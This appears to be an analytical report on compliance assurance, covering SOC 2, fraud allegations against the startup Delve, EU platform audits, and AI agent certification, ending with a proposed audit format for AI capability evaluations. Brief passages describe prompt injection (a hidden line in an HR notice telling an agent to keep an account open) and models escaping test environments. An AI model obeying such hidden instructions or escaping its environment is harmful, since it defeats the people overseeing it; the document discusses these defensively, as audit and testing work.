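Auditors of listed companies used to rely on peer review too. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, a clean peer review months before Andersen collapsed in 2002. Congress created the PCAOB that year.

The PCAOB's own inspectors make annual visits to firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and visit smaller ones at least every three years. The inspectors choose which audits to examine, and the PCAOB publishes many of the faults they find. It can also fine firms and bar individuals. None of this applies to SOC 2 reports, even when the same firm also audits listed companies. Liu's study of data breaches gives some reason to think that this kind of inspection would help SOC 2 as well.

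### The Delve leak

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build Delve, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Delve sold software that supposedly used AI agents to get companies through SOC 2 and similar schemes in days. Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal*, for the business magazine Inc., that Delve raised $32 million in July 2025 at a $300 million valuation and claimed more than 1,000 customers by January 2026.

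In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an anonymous email. The sender said Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to clients' audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik wrote to clients within days. He confirmed human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but called the sender's claims false and assured them that their audit reports were valid.

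The main accusation followed on March 18, 2026, when DeepDelver (2026) published *Delve* on the newsletter site Substack. DeepDelver alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, supplied clients with invented evidence such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and sent the results to audit firms that signed without real checks. The writer claimed to work for a client that had received the December email and to have investigated with people from several others. According to the post, two audit firms had handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over the previous six months.

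DeepDelver describes these firms as Indian "certification mills" with American shell companies. The serious allegation is that nobody did the audit work. The location of the staff proves little, since a licensed American firm can use people abroad if it supervises them properly.

The writer is anonymous and openly hostile to Delve, and Sherry reports speculation about a link to a competitor. But some of the post reflects badly on the writer's own employer. The company bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000, including an ISO 27001 certification and a penetration test (an attempt to break into its systems), then adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken a week. A competitor inventing a customer would not need such admissions, though it could have added them to be convincing.

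### What the 494 reports are said to show

DeepDelver counted 575 text files in the leaked set, 494 of them SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms. A sentence about endpoint security software appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports. An ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492, with only the company's name changed.

This overlap is suspicious but could have an innocent explanation. Many small software companies rent the same cloud services and use the same kinds of controls, and their compliance software suggests the wording. Identical test results are much harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports had the conclusions below.

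| Control | Conclusion in every Type II draft, according to DeepDelver | What makes it odd |
|---|---|---|
| The company documents security incidents and learns from them | Untestable, because there were no incidents | The same word is missing from the sentence every time |
| The company tells staff about significant changes in key roles | Untestable, because there were no such changes | Startups change people and roles often |
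| The company has cybersecurity insurance | Untestable, because there were no cyber incidents | The auditor could simply have asked for the policy |
| The company deletes a customer's data when the customer leaves | Untestable, because no customers left | Not one of the 259 companies lost a customer |

A rough calculation shows how unlikely the last result is. If each company has a 95% chance of losing no customers during the period its report covers, which DeepDelver puts at three months, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 259 lose none is 0.95^259, or about two in a million. At 99%, the chance is about 7%. An auditor who had read the conclusion in the insurance row would have seen that it did not answer the question.

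DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion, although the client had not yet filled in its description, diagrams or signature. Results written before anyone has done the tests are much more worrying than a blank template with standard opinion wording, which would be harmless if the auditor later did the tests and changed the text to fit.

DeepDelver alleges that several audit firms signed the template text. But the leaked documents were drafts, and neither they nor the comparison of their wording can show what an auditor did between the draft and the signature. To prove that auditors signed opinions without doing the work, someone would have to compare the drafts with the final reports and check the auditors' files for records of the tests.

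### Delve's defense

Delve published a rebuttal on March 20. According to Sherry, the company said that compliance platforms commonly use a fixed set of controls, so some overlap between reports is normal, and that its templates were only starting points. It also said that clients could choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent firms, which other platforms also used. Probably its most important argument was that it had "never signed an audit report," as quoted in a press report carried by Infinity Compliance.

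That argument is correct that the firm that signs an opinion is responsible for it, whoever wrote the first draft. But it does not address the allegation that Delve supplied the tests and results, nor does the use of shared controls explain why the findings were also shared.

In early April the founders went further, with Kaushik writing in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that someone had bought Delve's service under false pretenses, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. He called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. His examples concern the product's AI features, automated tests, use of open-source code and policy templates. He does not address the 259 identical sets of test conclusions.

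Kaushik's two accounts of the leak can both be true, because a person with bad motives could have downloaded a document that Delve had exposed by mistake. The documents could also be genuine even if they were stolen. Kaushik describes the spreadsheet as Delve's own, so the dispute is mostly about what the drafts mean.

He also admitted that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He said the company was removing some firms from its auditor network, offering active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and stopping any automation that interacted with audit workflows. It would also make sure customers could talk directly to their auditors. These changes are sensible, but Kaushik doesn't say what the automation had been doing.

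### Customers, Y Combinator and the courts

Several of Delve's clients reacted before anyone had established the facts. According to Sherry, the AI agent company Bland hired an independent auditor to review its materials, and the sales software company 11x said it would change providers. Lovable, whose product writes software, said it had already moved to Delve's competitor Vanta in late 2025. Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software, started an internal audit and found gaps "between policy and implementation". Those gaps support the claim that some of Delve's clients lacked controls they had described, but they don't show who knew the controls were missing.

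Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. The Tech reports that Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed that the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. An investor can end a relationship without proof of fraud, so the decision is weak evidence about the assurance reports.

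Delve also became a defendant in a lawsuit about a data breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. ComplianceHub, a compliance news site, reports that five class actions were filed against Mercor in the first week of April. The plaintiffs in *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, a case in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, amended their complaint on April 5 to name Delve and the company behind LiteLLM alongside Mercor.

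LiteLLM is an open-source library that many companies use to connect to AI models. On March 27, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of it, which stayed available for about 40 minutes. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve, and the plaintiffs allege that both were based on fabricated evidence. Mercor was not a Delve customer.

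The plaintiffs cite at least 494 fabricated reports, the same figure as DeepDelver's, so their complaint should not count as independent confirmation. Causation is also difficult to argue, because even if LiteLLM's report was worthless, they would need to connect that to the theft of the credentials or to Mercor's decision to use the library. A careful auditor might have found weak protection for the credentials or nothing wrong. LiteLLM left Delve after the breach and said it would get new certifications through Vanta. The plaintiffs treat this as an implicit admission, but a company in its position would have had good reason to leave either way.

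ComplianceHub noted in April that the claims were unproven and that no defendant had been found liable. Neither its coverage that month nor The Tech's mentions a government investigation of Delve. The lawsuit could reveal more than the public argument if it forces the parties to produce signed reports and auditors' working papers.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on flawed certifications might face legal exposure. A Delve client that gave customers a false report in good faith is in a better position than one that knew its board minutes were invented, but both now have to explain the report.

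### Who could have noticed sooner?

If DeepDelver's account is broadly right, several people had a chance to stop these reports.

| Who | What they could have seen | Why they might not have acted |
|---|---|---|
| The company's management | Evidence of meetings and tests that never happened | It wanted the report quickly, or had never been through a proper audit |
| The auditor | Results written before any testing | DeepDelver alleges that the auditors went along with it |
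| A customer | A conclusion about insurance that made no sense | It had not read the report, or took the sentence for a typing error |
| A peer reviewer | The same results in several files | The review might come years later and include only one SOC 2 file |
| A state board | A complaint with several reports attached | Few people outside the vendor and the auditor had several reports |

Identical text is very easy to find once someone has the files, and DeepDelver found it by searching for a few sentences. But SOC 2 reports are confidential, with good reason, since they can contain network diagrams and other details that help attackers. That confidentiality would also protect an auditor who copied text, because a customer who receives one report from each vendor may never hold two from the same auditor.

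DeepDelver says that many large buyers never looked at the company's SOC 2 report, but others asked to see its penetration test, which it had never had, and its latest risk assessment. These requests exposed gaps, and the company lost several deals as a result, even though it had a SOC 2 report throughout.

Complex Systems' *Delve into compliance theatre*, a podcast episode whose host finds the allegations credible, calls SOC 2 one of several compliance regimes that are viral by design. A company with a SOC 2 report has to manage the risks from its vendors, so it asks them for reports, and they ask their own vendors. This spreads good practice if the auditors do their work. It also creates many first-time buyers who know little about what an audit should involve, and other companies can then rely on a weak report when they review their vendors.

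### The AICPA's response

The AICPA had warned about hurried SOC 2 work before DeepDelver's post. The AICPA's April 2026 ethics guidance on contracts with tool providers at least addresses a relationship that the ordinary independence rules handle poorly.

Peer review changed next. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA warned peer reviewers in a May 2026 alert that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough to detect these risks. Reviewers should find out how a firm uses compliance platforms, whether its deadlines are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If they see signs of elevated risk, they may select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners. They compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's to look for copied work.

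A reviewer is much more likely to detect copying by comparing five files than by reading one, at least at a firm that copies most of its work. This assumes that the reviewer picks the five engagements at random and needs at least two copied ones to spot the pattern.

| Share of the firm's reports that come from one template | Chance that five random files include at least two of them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
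| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 90% | More than 99.9% |

The method would almost certainly expose a firm that did nothing but sign template reports, but it is much less reliable for a large firm where only one team does this. Choosing files from different partners could make the copying harder to detect, because a reviewer who takes one file from each partner will never see two from the partner who copies. A reviewer who suspects one partner would do better to take several of that partner's files.

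From June 1, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms with SOC 2 practices, contact the lead reviewers early and help them choose engagements. These reviews also continue to receive enhanced oversight, in which a subject expert checks the peer reviewer's conclusions on a particular engagement. According to the journal, enhanced oversight has improved the work of both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s, but a member of the AICPA's peer review team wrote the article, and it gives no figures.

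A proposed SOC Quality Center could add to this. The AICPA already has quality centers for audits of government bodies and employee benefit plans. Membership is voluntary, and member firms accept extra requirements, such as making their peer review reports public. A similar center for SOC work would let careful firms distinguish themselves, but it would do little about firms that don't join unless buyers began to ask for membership.

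### Private equity and the wider incentives

The profession is also debating whether outside investors threaten auditors' independence. In 2024, Grant Thornton and Baker Tilly sold stakes in their American businesses to private equity groups. State laws generally require accountants to control the firm that signs audit opinions, so these deals split each business in two. The accountants keep the audit firm, while investors buy into a separate company that does the tax and consulting work and often supplies the audit firm with staff and technology.

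An investor may also own companies that the firm audits. If a fund had a stake in both the payroll processor and the company that employs the audit staff, a customer might reasonably doubt the auditors' independence even if they followed every procedure. Investors may also push for faster growth, though partners in traditional firms want profits too, and outside money can pay for better training and tools. In Delve's case, the outside money went into the software vendor, and rules about who may own an audit firm do not apply to vendors.

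The AICPA's measures should make copying reports riskier, and auditors who expect their reports to be compared have a reason to do the tests. The measures do much less to reduce demand for cheap, fast reports, which comes from buyers who only check that a report exists. The AICPA also has no power over a software company that isn't an accounting firm, so if it removed every auditor in such a company's network, the company could look for others.

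Peer reviews are also infrequent, so a firm that starts producing template reports just after one could continue for nearly three years before the next. Even then, the reviewer looks more closely at several files only after noticing a risk. The AICPA could avoid both problems by requiring auditors to file every SOC 2 report with it in confidence and then searching the collection for copied test results. The collection would be a very attractive target for hackers, so the AICPA would have to protect it, and an auditor could use a computer to reword each report. Rewording would not hide implausible patterns in the results, though, such as auditors reporting that 259 companies all went three months without losing a customer.

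## How has this kind of assurance been applied to algorithms and AI systems?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 Type II reports. Businesses that send them confidential data ask for these reports, as they would from a payroll processor. Neither company presents its report as an opinion on how well it tests its models. The European Union's audits of large online platforms and a new American scheme for AI agents have come closer to examining how algorithms behave.

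### What AI developers' SOC 2 reports cover

OpenAI's latest report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, according to its *Trust Portal*. The previous one covered the first half of 2025, so there is no gap between them. The auditor examined security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. This scope is broad, since only 7% of the SOC 2 reports in CBIZ's study covered privacy.

OpenAI left out only the processing integrity category, which includes accuracy and is where a customer might expect a chatbot's wrong answers to be covered. If that category were included, the auditor would judge the controls against OpenAI's commitments. Wrong answers don't breach a company's commitments if it never promised correct ones.

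OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products. Six of them, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding assistant Codex, are in scope for SOC 2 and for two ISO standards on information security and privacy. The list covers products rather than models, so the API stays in scope when OpenAI puts a new model behind it. This makes sense for customer data, because the rules on which employees may read a customer's files don't need to change with the model, but not for dangerous capabilities, since the new model may be able to do things that the old one couldn't.

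Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II among the credentials for its commercial products, and introduces the list with its commitment to "the safety and security of our users' information", where "safety" refers to the information. *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), from Texas's approval program for cloud services (TX-RAMP), similarly describes Claude for Enterprise as part of Anthropic's SOC 2-assessed production systems. It also mentions single sign-on, audit logs and adjustable data retention, which are concerns of a customer's IT department.

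A SOC 2 audit could still involve model testing indirectly. Suppose a developer has a control that requires its safety team to approve each new model before release. The auditor could select five releases and confirm that the team approved each one, but this would not show that the tests behind the approvals were hard enough to reveal a dangerous capability.

Ordinary security controls can also matter for AI safety, because someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can run it without the developer's safeguards. A SOC 2 opinion is relevant to that risk only if the system description includes the machines that store the weights. A customer would have to check this in the report itself.

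### The Digital Services Act audits

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense (Article 37). The European Commission designates services as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor examines whether the company has met its duties under the Act, several of which concern algorithms. For instance, the company must assess the risks its services create, including through the systems that recommend content (Article 34), and reduce those risks (Article 35).

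The Act settles several matters that a company can decide for itself in a SOC 2 engagement:

- The law sets the scope, so a platform cannot leave out an awkward duty.
- The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.
- The auditor cannot have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot take a fee that depends on the result.
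- The company must publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

The company still picks its auditor, so the commercial pressure on the auditor is weaker than in SOC 2 but has not gone away.

The Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how to do the audits. Shea Brown of BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms, writes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that the Commission explicitly benchmarked its method to ISAE 3000, required reasonable assurance, and referred to ISQM 1, the IAASB's standard for quality management in audit firms. An accountant used to SOC 2 work would therefore recognize most of the method.

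Under the European rules, however, the auditor concludes on each duty separately, and each conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, whereas a SOC 2 auditor weighs the exceptions and can still give a clean opinion. The European approach leaves less room for leniency, but it also makes the overall opinion a poor summary, because a platform that failed one minor duty gets the same result as one that failed most of them. Readers therefore need the separate conclusions. If the auditor could not reach a conclusion on some point, the report has to explain why.

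### Where the criteria ran out

Some duties in the Act are easy to turn into a test of an algorithm. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. An auditor could create accounts with very different histories, switch on that version, and see whether the recommendations still differ. The auditor could also inspect which data the code uses.

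Article 35 is much harder to audit, because it requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Suppose two video platforms each say they have reduced how often they recommend videos about self-harm to teenagers. One platform's auditor might run 200 test accounts and accept no more than one such video in 10,000 recommendations. The other's might accept a documented risk assessment and proof that the platform had installed a filter. Both auditors could reach a positive conclusion, and someone comparing their reports would learn little about which platform is safer for teenagers. The IAASB's test of reliability is meant to prevent this, because it requires that different practitioners get reasonably consistent results.

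According to Brown, most of the requirements in the early audits were procedural, such as whether the platform had a risk management process, documented its systems and followed its own policies. The Big Four accounting firms could assess these. But there were few criteria for how the algorithms themselves should behave, so each audit firm worked from the text of the law and decided for itself what would be sufficient. Brown calls this a failure to develop criteria, not a failure of the assurance framework.

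Brown's account fits the wording of the Act, but he is not neutral. His firm, BABL AI, lobbied for the Commission's approach, and he says the outcome vindicates it. The firm also sells audits and certifies algorithm auditors. If accountants can manage the procedural work but the field is not ready for the technical work, platforms will need more firms like his. But he also wants other governments to use ISAE 3000 for AI, and admitting that the first large trial lacked technical criteria does not obviously help his case.

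Brown's claim that the framework "held" is harder to accept. On a strict reading of ISAE 3000, a practitioner who lacks suitable criteria for the algorithms' behavior should leave that behavior out of the audit, but the law requires an audit of every duty. The firms got around this by writing their own criteria, which the standard permits, but readers then have to trust each firm's judgment on the hardest part of the audit. Brown also offers no evidence that the audits changed how any platform's algorithms behave, which would be the most useful thing to know about the audits.

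### A public catalogue for AI services

Germany's BSI had already tried to supply criteria of this kind. In 2021 it published AIC4, a catalogue for AI services that companies offer through the cloud. AIC4 builds on C5, its catalogue for cloud security, and auditors likewise apply it under ISAE 3000. It adds criteria on the following:

- security and robustness, including resistance to deliberate manipulation
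- performance and reliability
- the quality and management of data
- explainability
- bias

These criteria address a model's behavior much more directly than the Trust Services Criteria do. But the BSI could not set one acceptable error rate for services as different as translation and fraud detection, so much depends on the measures and limits each provider chooses. An auditor can check that the provider defined an acceptable error rate, tested the model against it and dealt with the failures. The customer still has to decide whether that rate is good enough for its own purposes, much as it would with a promise of 99.95% availability.

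It is unclear how many providers have an AIC4 attestation, because providers normally share such reports with customers rather than the public. The catalogue is also poorly suited to AI developers' tests for dangerous capabilities. The BSI wrote it for customers who want to know whether a service works properly and safely for them, and a model could meet all its criteria and still be very good at helping someone design a weapon.

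### The AICPA and AIUC-1

In October 2026, the AICPA announced a joint offering with a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, the startup's own standard for AI agents. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending emails or changing records. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It is still in a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

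AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover risks that existing certifications leave out, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads.

A SOC 2 auditor would check whether the payroll processor's account-closing agent worked in ordinary use by comparing HR records with closure times for a sample of employees who left. A tester under AIUC-1 might check whether someone can trick the agent by sending it an HR notice with a hidden line telling it to leave the account open.

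Several organizations share the work. The division below describes AIUC-1 before the AICPA's announcement, and the joint offering may change it.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing which agents to assess, usually the riskiest first | The company, with AIUC |
| Finding gaps and fixing them | The company, with AIUC's help |
| Examining policies, processes and operational controls | An outside auditor |
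| Attacking the agent to see how it responds | AIUC, with new tests every quarter |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |

The first two steps come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped to develop the standard. It says the whole assessment typically takes four to eight weeks. In February 2026, Schellman, the accounting firm that examined OneTrust, described the split between testing and auditing. Another auditor, the British Standards Institution (not the German agency with the same initials), offers only the "Operational Controls Audit", according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The audit firm Sensiba describes more technical work, in which the auditor reviews code, configuration and logs before the adversarial prompts begin. At the end, the company gets a certificate, a full audit report and a badge to show to buyers, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*.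 As with SOC 2, the report is more useful to buyers than the badge.

Quarterly tests improve on an annual report because a company can replace the model inside an agent overnight. A new version could still run untested for up to three months, unless the company has to request a new test after a major change. Zeltser also points out that documents alone can be enough for some of the standard's categories of control, without observing the agent at work.

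### What 900 tests can show

In August 2026, KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, one of its own agents. KPMG (2026) says the agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection attacks and attempts to make it produce false information. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the tests identified no critical or major vulnerabilities but acknowledged that the certificate does not eliminate risk.

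The sampling formula for the leavers gives a rough idea of what 900 tests could establish. If testers drew 900 interactions at random from an agent's normal work and found no failures, they could rule out a failure rate above 0.33% at 95% confidence. An agent with that failure rate would fail about 330 times in a month of 100,000 requests.

Even this limit does not apply directly to KPMG's agent, because the absence of major vulnerabilities does not mean that it passed every test. The tests were also deliberately difficult, so the agent might do better in ordinary use. It might do worse against a determined attacker, who can study it and try methods the testers never thought of. The 900 tests are good evidence that the agent resists the kinds of attack the testers used, but they don't support an estimate of its general failure rate.

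### Too many jobs for one company

AIUC writes the standard, helps companies meet it, tests their AI agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and offers insurance. Fortune (2025) reports that it raised $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic.

AIUC has a good reason to be strict when it insures the agents it certifies, because it has to pay for the damage if an unsafe agent passes. It lacks this incentive for agents it doesn't insure. For those, it earns fees from companies that want to pass, and it has already helped those companies fix the problems its own testers look for. A financial auditor could not normally combine these roles.

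The auditors are also in a similar position to those who get clients from compliance software vendors, an arrangement the AICPA warned about in April 2026. An audit firm that needs AIUC's accreditation, and perhaps its referrals, could come to rely on AIUC in the same way. Whether it does will depend on the contracts, which buyers cannot see. KPMG's relationship with AIUC is more complicated because KPMG bought a certificate from the startup, which at the time mentioned a possible "broader assurance relationship" between them.

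The AICPA's involvement could help, because accountants who sign an opinion under its attestation standards must follow its independence rules and undergo peer review. Having their results appear alongside an accountant's report does not make AIUC's testers subject to those rules. If the joint offering relies on their tests, the most important safeguard would be for the accountant to check them independently, perhaps by re-running a sample of the attacks.

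### ISO 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organization manages its use or development of AI. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and KPMG is also certified.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the certification body first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then examines whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Anthropic's certificate would therefore normally run until early 2028, regardless of how many models the company released in the meantime.

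That is reasonable for a certificate about an organization. A company that assesses the risks of each new model, assigns people to deal with them and learns from its mistakes does not need a new management system for every release. But a user learns almost nothing about a particular model from the certificate. Brown gives the example of a company that has excellent governance documents but deploys a biased hiring model. An audit of the management system would not catch the bias, but an audit of the model's decisions might.

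Brown sells assurance engagements, which he prefers for questions about a particular system, but the difference he describes follows from what the standard covers. Anthropic's certificate is for its "AI management system", as stated in the first sentence of the announcement, although the title uses the broader term "responsible AI".

The rules for bodies that certify AI management systems are also new. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for these bodies, including rules on competence in AI (ISO, 2025). Anthropic's certificate and other early ones were issued before then. Anthropic's certifier was accredited and would have followed the general standard for certification bodies, so the timing is no reason to dismiss the certificate.

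### The accountants' case for doing this work

Accountants argue that AI assurance is a natural extension of their existing work. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA says that accountants' credibility and skills position them well to meet the need for trust. The article cites their objectivity, independence and strict licensing, but describes evaluating AI systems as "still very much an emerging area".

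The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart made a similar case in a joint paper in July 2025. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) calls accountants "uniquely positioned" and mentions PwC as a firm already doing the work. PwC (2025) launched a commercial service called Assurance for AI in June 2025. According to the joint paper, as reported in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, many firms already offer related services, from risk assessments to tests of whether a model meets performance criteria, and several challenges will affect how quickly the market grows.

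These organizations all stand to gain from the market they describe, and "uniquely" is an overstatement. Accountants have working rules on evidence, independence and reporting that AI testing firms would otherwise have to invent. They also hold licenses they can lose, unlike a startup's testers. But the same was true of SOC 2, where licenses and ethics rules did not prevent a market in hurried template reports. An accountant's license also doesn't show that its holder can tell a demanding test of a language model from an easy one.

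The DSA audits and AIUC-1 suggest a narrower case for accountants, as part of a team with engineers who can judge the tests. In both, established audit firms were comfortable with policies, records and controls. But the field was unprepared for the technical side of the DSA audits, and under AIUC-1 a startup does the attack testing.

### Assuring a process and assuring behavior

The schemes differ in who sets the rules, what the public can see, and how closely the examiner inspects the algorithm.

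| Scheme | What someone examines | Who writes the criteria | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over a service | The AICPA, with the company's own commitments | That a report exists |
| DSA audit | A platform's compliance with its legal duties | EU lawmakers, with each audit firm filling the gaps | The report, without confidential parts |
| AIC4 | An AI cloud service and the controls around it | The German BSI, with limits that the provider chooses | Little |
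| AIUC-1 | An agent's safeguards and how it responds to attacks | AIUC | A badge |
| ISO 42001 | How an organization manages AI | ISO | A certificate |

Auditors can assure a process with existing methods, by looking for records that people followed the policy. The result stays useful after a new model comes out, provided the company keeps following the policy. However, a company can follow its process perfectly even if the process is poor.

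A conclusion about behavior is more informative, but someone first has to define a word like "safe" or "effective" in measurable terms. The DSA auditors mostly had to do this themselves. The conclusion also applies only to one version of a system under particular conditions, so it can be out of date within weeks. A customer relying on the payroll processor's agent would want both kinds of assurance: a test showing that the current agent ignores hidden instructions, and evidence that the company repeats the test before it installs a new model.

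An AI developer's evaluations follow a procedure and produce results that describe what a model can do. An auditor could check that the developer ran every test it said it would, on the model it actually released, and reported the bad results along with the good ones. These checks are close to ordinary audit work and don't require the auditor to decide whether the model is dangerous. But if the tests were too easy, they could not have revealed the danger, and the auditor would still confirm that the record of them was accurate.

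## What would an assurance report on AI evaluation processes have to contain?

None of the schemes described so far produces an opinion on how an AI developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The nearest precedent is probably an outside review of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. As OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains, few organizations outside the major developers could have repeated the experiments, so the assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results instead. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. An assurance report would go further by giving a signed opinion on whether the testing met stated criteria.

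### How a developer runs an evaluation

An AI evaluation starts with a risk, such as a model helping amateurs break into company networks. The developer builds or buys tasks that stand in for this risk. Staff then adjust the prompts, tools and computing budget to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They run the model on the tasks, often several times each, and a program, a person or another AI model grades the answers. Finally, staff interpret the scores and decide whether to release the model, add safeguards first or wait. They usually do this under a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and how it will respond to particular results. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, internal teams working under such frameworks typically assess first what the model can do, then whether the safeguards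 around it are good enough.

### A report on the SOC 2 pattern

This section proposes a report format that does not yet exist. The Journal of Accountancy expects assurance reports on AI to resemble SOC reports in some respects, so SOC 2 is a natural starting point.

Suppose a developer's safety framework covers hacking. The developer scores each new model on 200 tasks, kept separate from its practice tasks. If a model solves 60% or more of the 200, the framework requires extra safeguards before release.

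The developer's management would first sign an assertion covering named models and a stated period. Management would state that its description of the evaluation process is accurate, that its controls met the criteria, and that the scores it published follow from the tests it ran. The statement about scores has no counterpart in SOC 2, but it belongs here because most readers want to know whether they can trust the scores, and a company with generally good controls could still publish a wrong one.

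The description would explain which risks the developer tests for, where the tasks come from, how staff draw out the model's abilities, who grades the answers and who decides on release. It should also state what kind of user each test is meant to represent, because a model that gives a beginner no useful help with hacking might still be very useful to an expert. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, notes that some evaluations represent a typical user and others a specialist or a malicious one.

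The principal commitments in the description would come from the developer's safety framework, and the system incidents would include invalid tests and models that escaped their test environments. A developer with an undemanding framework would find it easier to get a clean opinion, just as a company that promises less availability does.

The report would need firmer rules on scope than SOC 2 has. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that a vendor first has to work out which risks it is trying to reduce, and that this later helps determine the criteria. She calls this "scope negotiation", and a developer could use it to leave out an awkward test. The description should therefore list every model the developer released or used internally during the period and every risk in its framework, and give a reason wherever the developer did not run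 a test.

### Eight control objectives

The longest part of the report would set out the controls, the auditor's tests and the results. The objectives below cover points where an evaluation can easily go wrong or mislead readers.

| Objective | Example of a control | The auditor's test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model it tested | The release system compares a digital fingerprint of the model with that of the tested version and blocks a mismatch | Compare the fingerprints and settings for every release |
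| Staff fix thresholds before they see results | Staff file the test plan and thresholds in a time-stamped record before the first scored run | Compare the time stamps with the run logs and look for later edits |
| Staff try hard enough to draw out the model's ability | The plan sets a minimum budget, the tools and the number of attempts | Compare the plan with the logs, and have a specialist try to beat the reported score |
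| The developer reports all runs | The system numbers every run, and staff record why they exclude any | Compare the run numbers with records of computing use, and read the reasons |
| Somebody checks the grading | Experts re-grade a random sample, including answers that passed | Re-grade some answers independently and compare |
| Test environments are isolated | Before each run, a program tries to reach the internet and stops the test if it succeeds | Repeat the attempt from inside the environments and inspect network logs |
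| The people who judge the results can delay a release | A release needs the signature of a safety lead who does not report to the product team | Check the signature and dates for every release, and look for objections that managers overrode |
| Late changes trigger a retest | A written rule says which changes require which tests | List every change between testing and release, and check each against the rule |

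Complete logs would let the auditor trace a published score back to each answer. Re-running a sample of tasks would show whether the recorded setup produces scores close to the reported ones.

A matching fingerprint shows that the developer released the same model, but the same model can perform differently depending on how a company runs it. In *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, government institutes from nine countries and the EU warn that a provider may run a compressed version or limit how much text the model can take in. The auditor should therefore also compare the settings. Safeguards may legitimately differ, since testers often switch them off to see what the underlying model can do, but the description should disclose any difference.

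The Network considers preregistration best practice for thresholds. Evaluators settle the experiments, and even draft the results report, before they start work with the model. Without such a record, a developer that set a threshold of 60% and whose model then scored 63% might try to justify raising the threshold to 65%. The record's time stamps would reveal that change, but they would not show whether 60% was sensible.

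Adequate effort is probably the hardest objective to audit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower limit on what the model could do. A developer cannot keep raising the budget until scores stop rising, so it has to specify a plausible attacker in its plan and test with the resources that attacker would have. An accountant can check whether staff followed the plan, but a specialist has to judge whether the plan was good. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding assistant. This is a reasonable minimum for OpenAI's models, but an auditor should not treat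 the use of a developer's preferred tool as proof of adequate effort.

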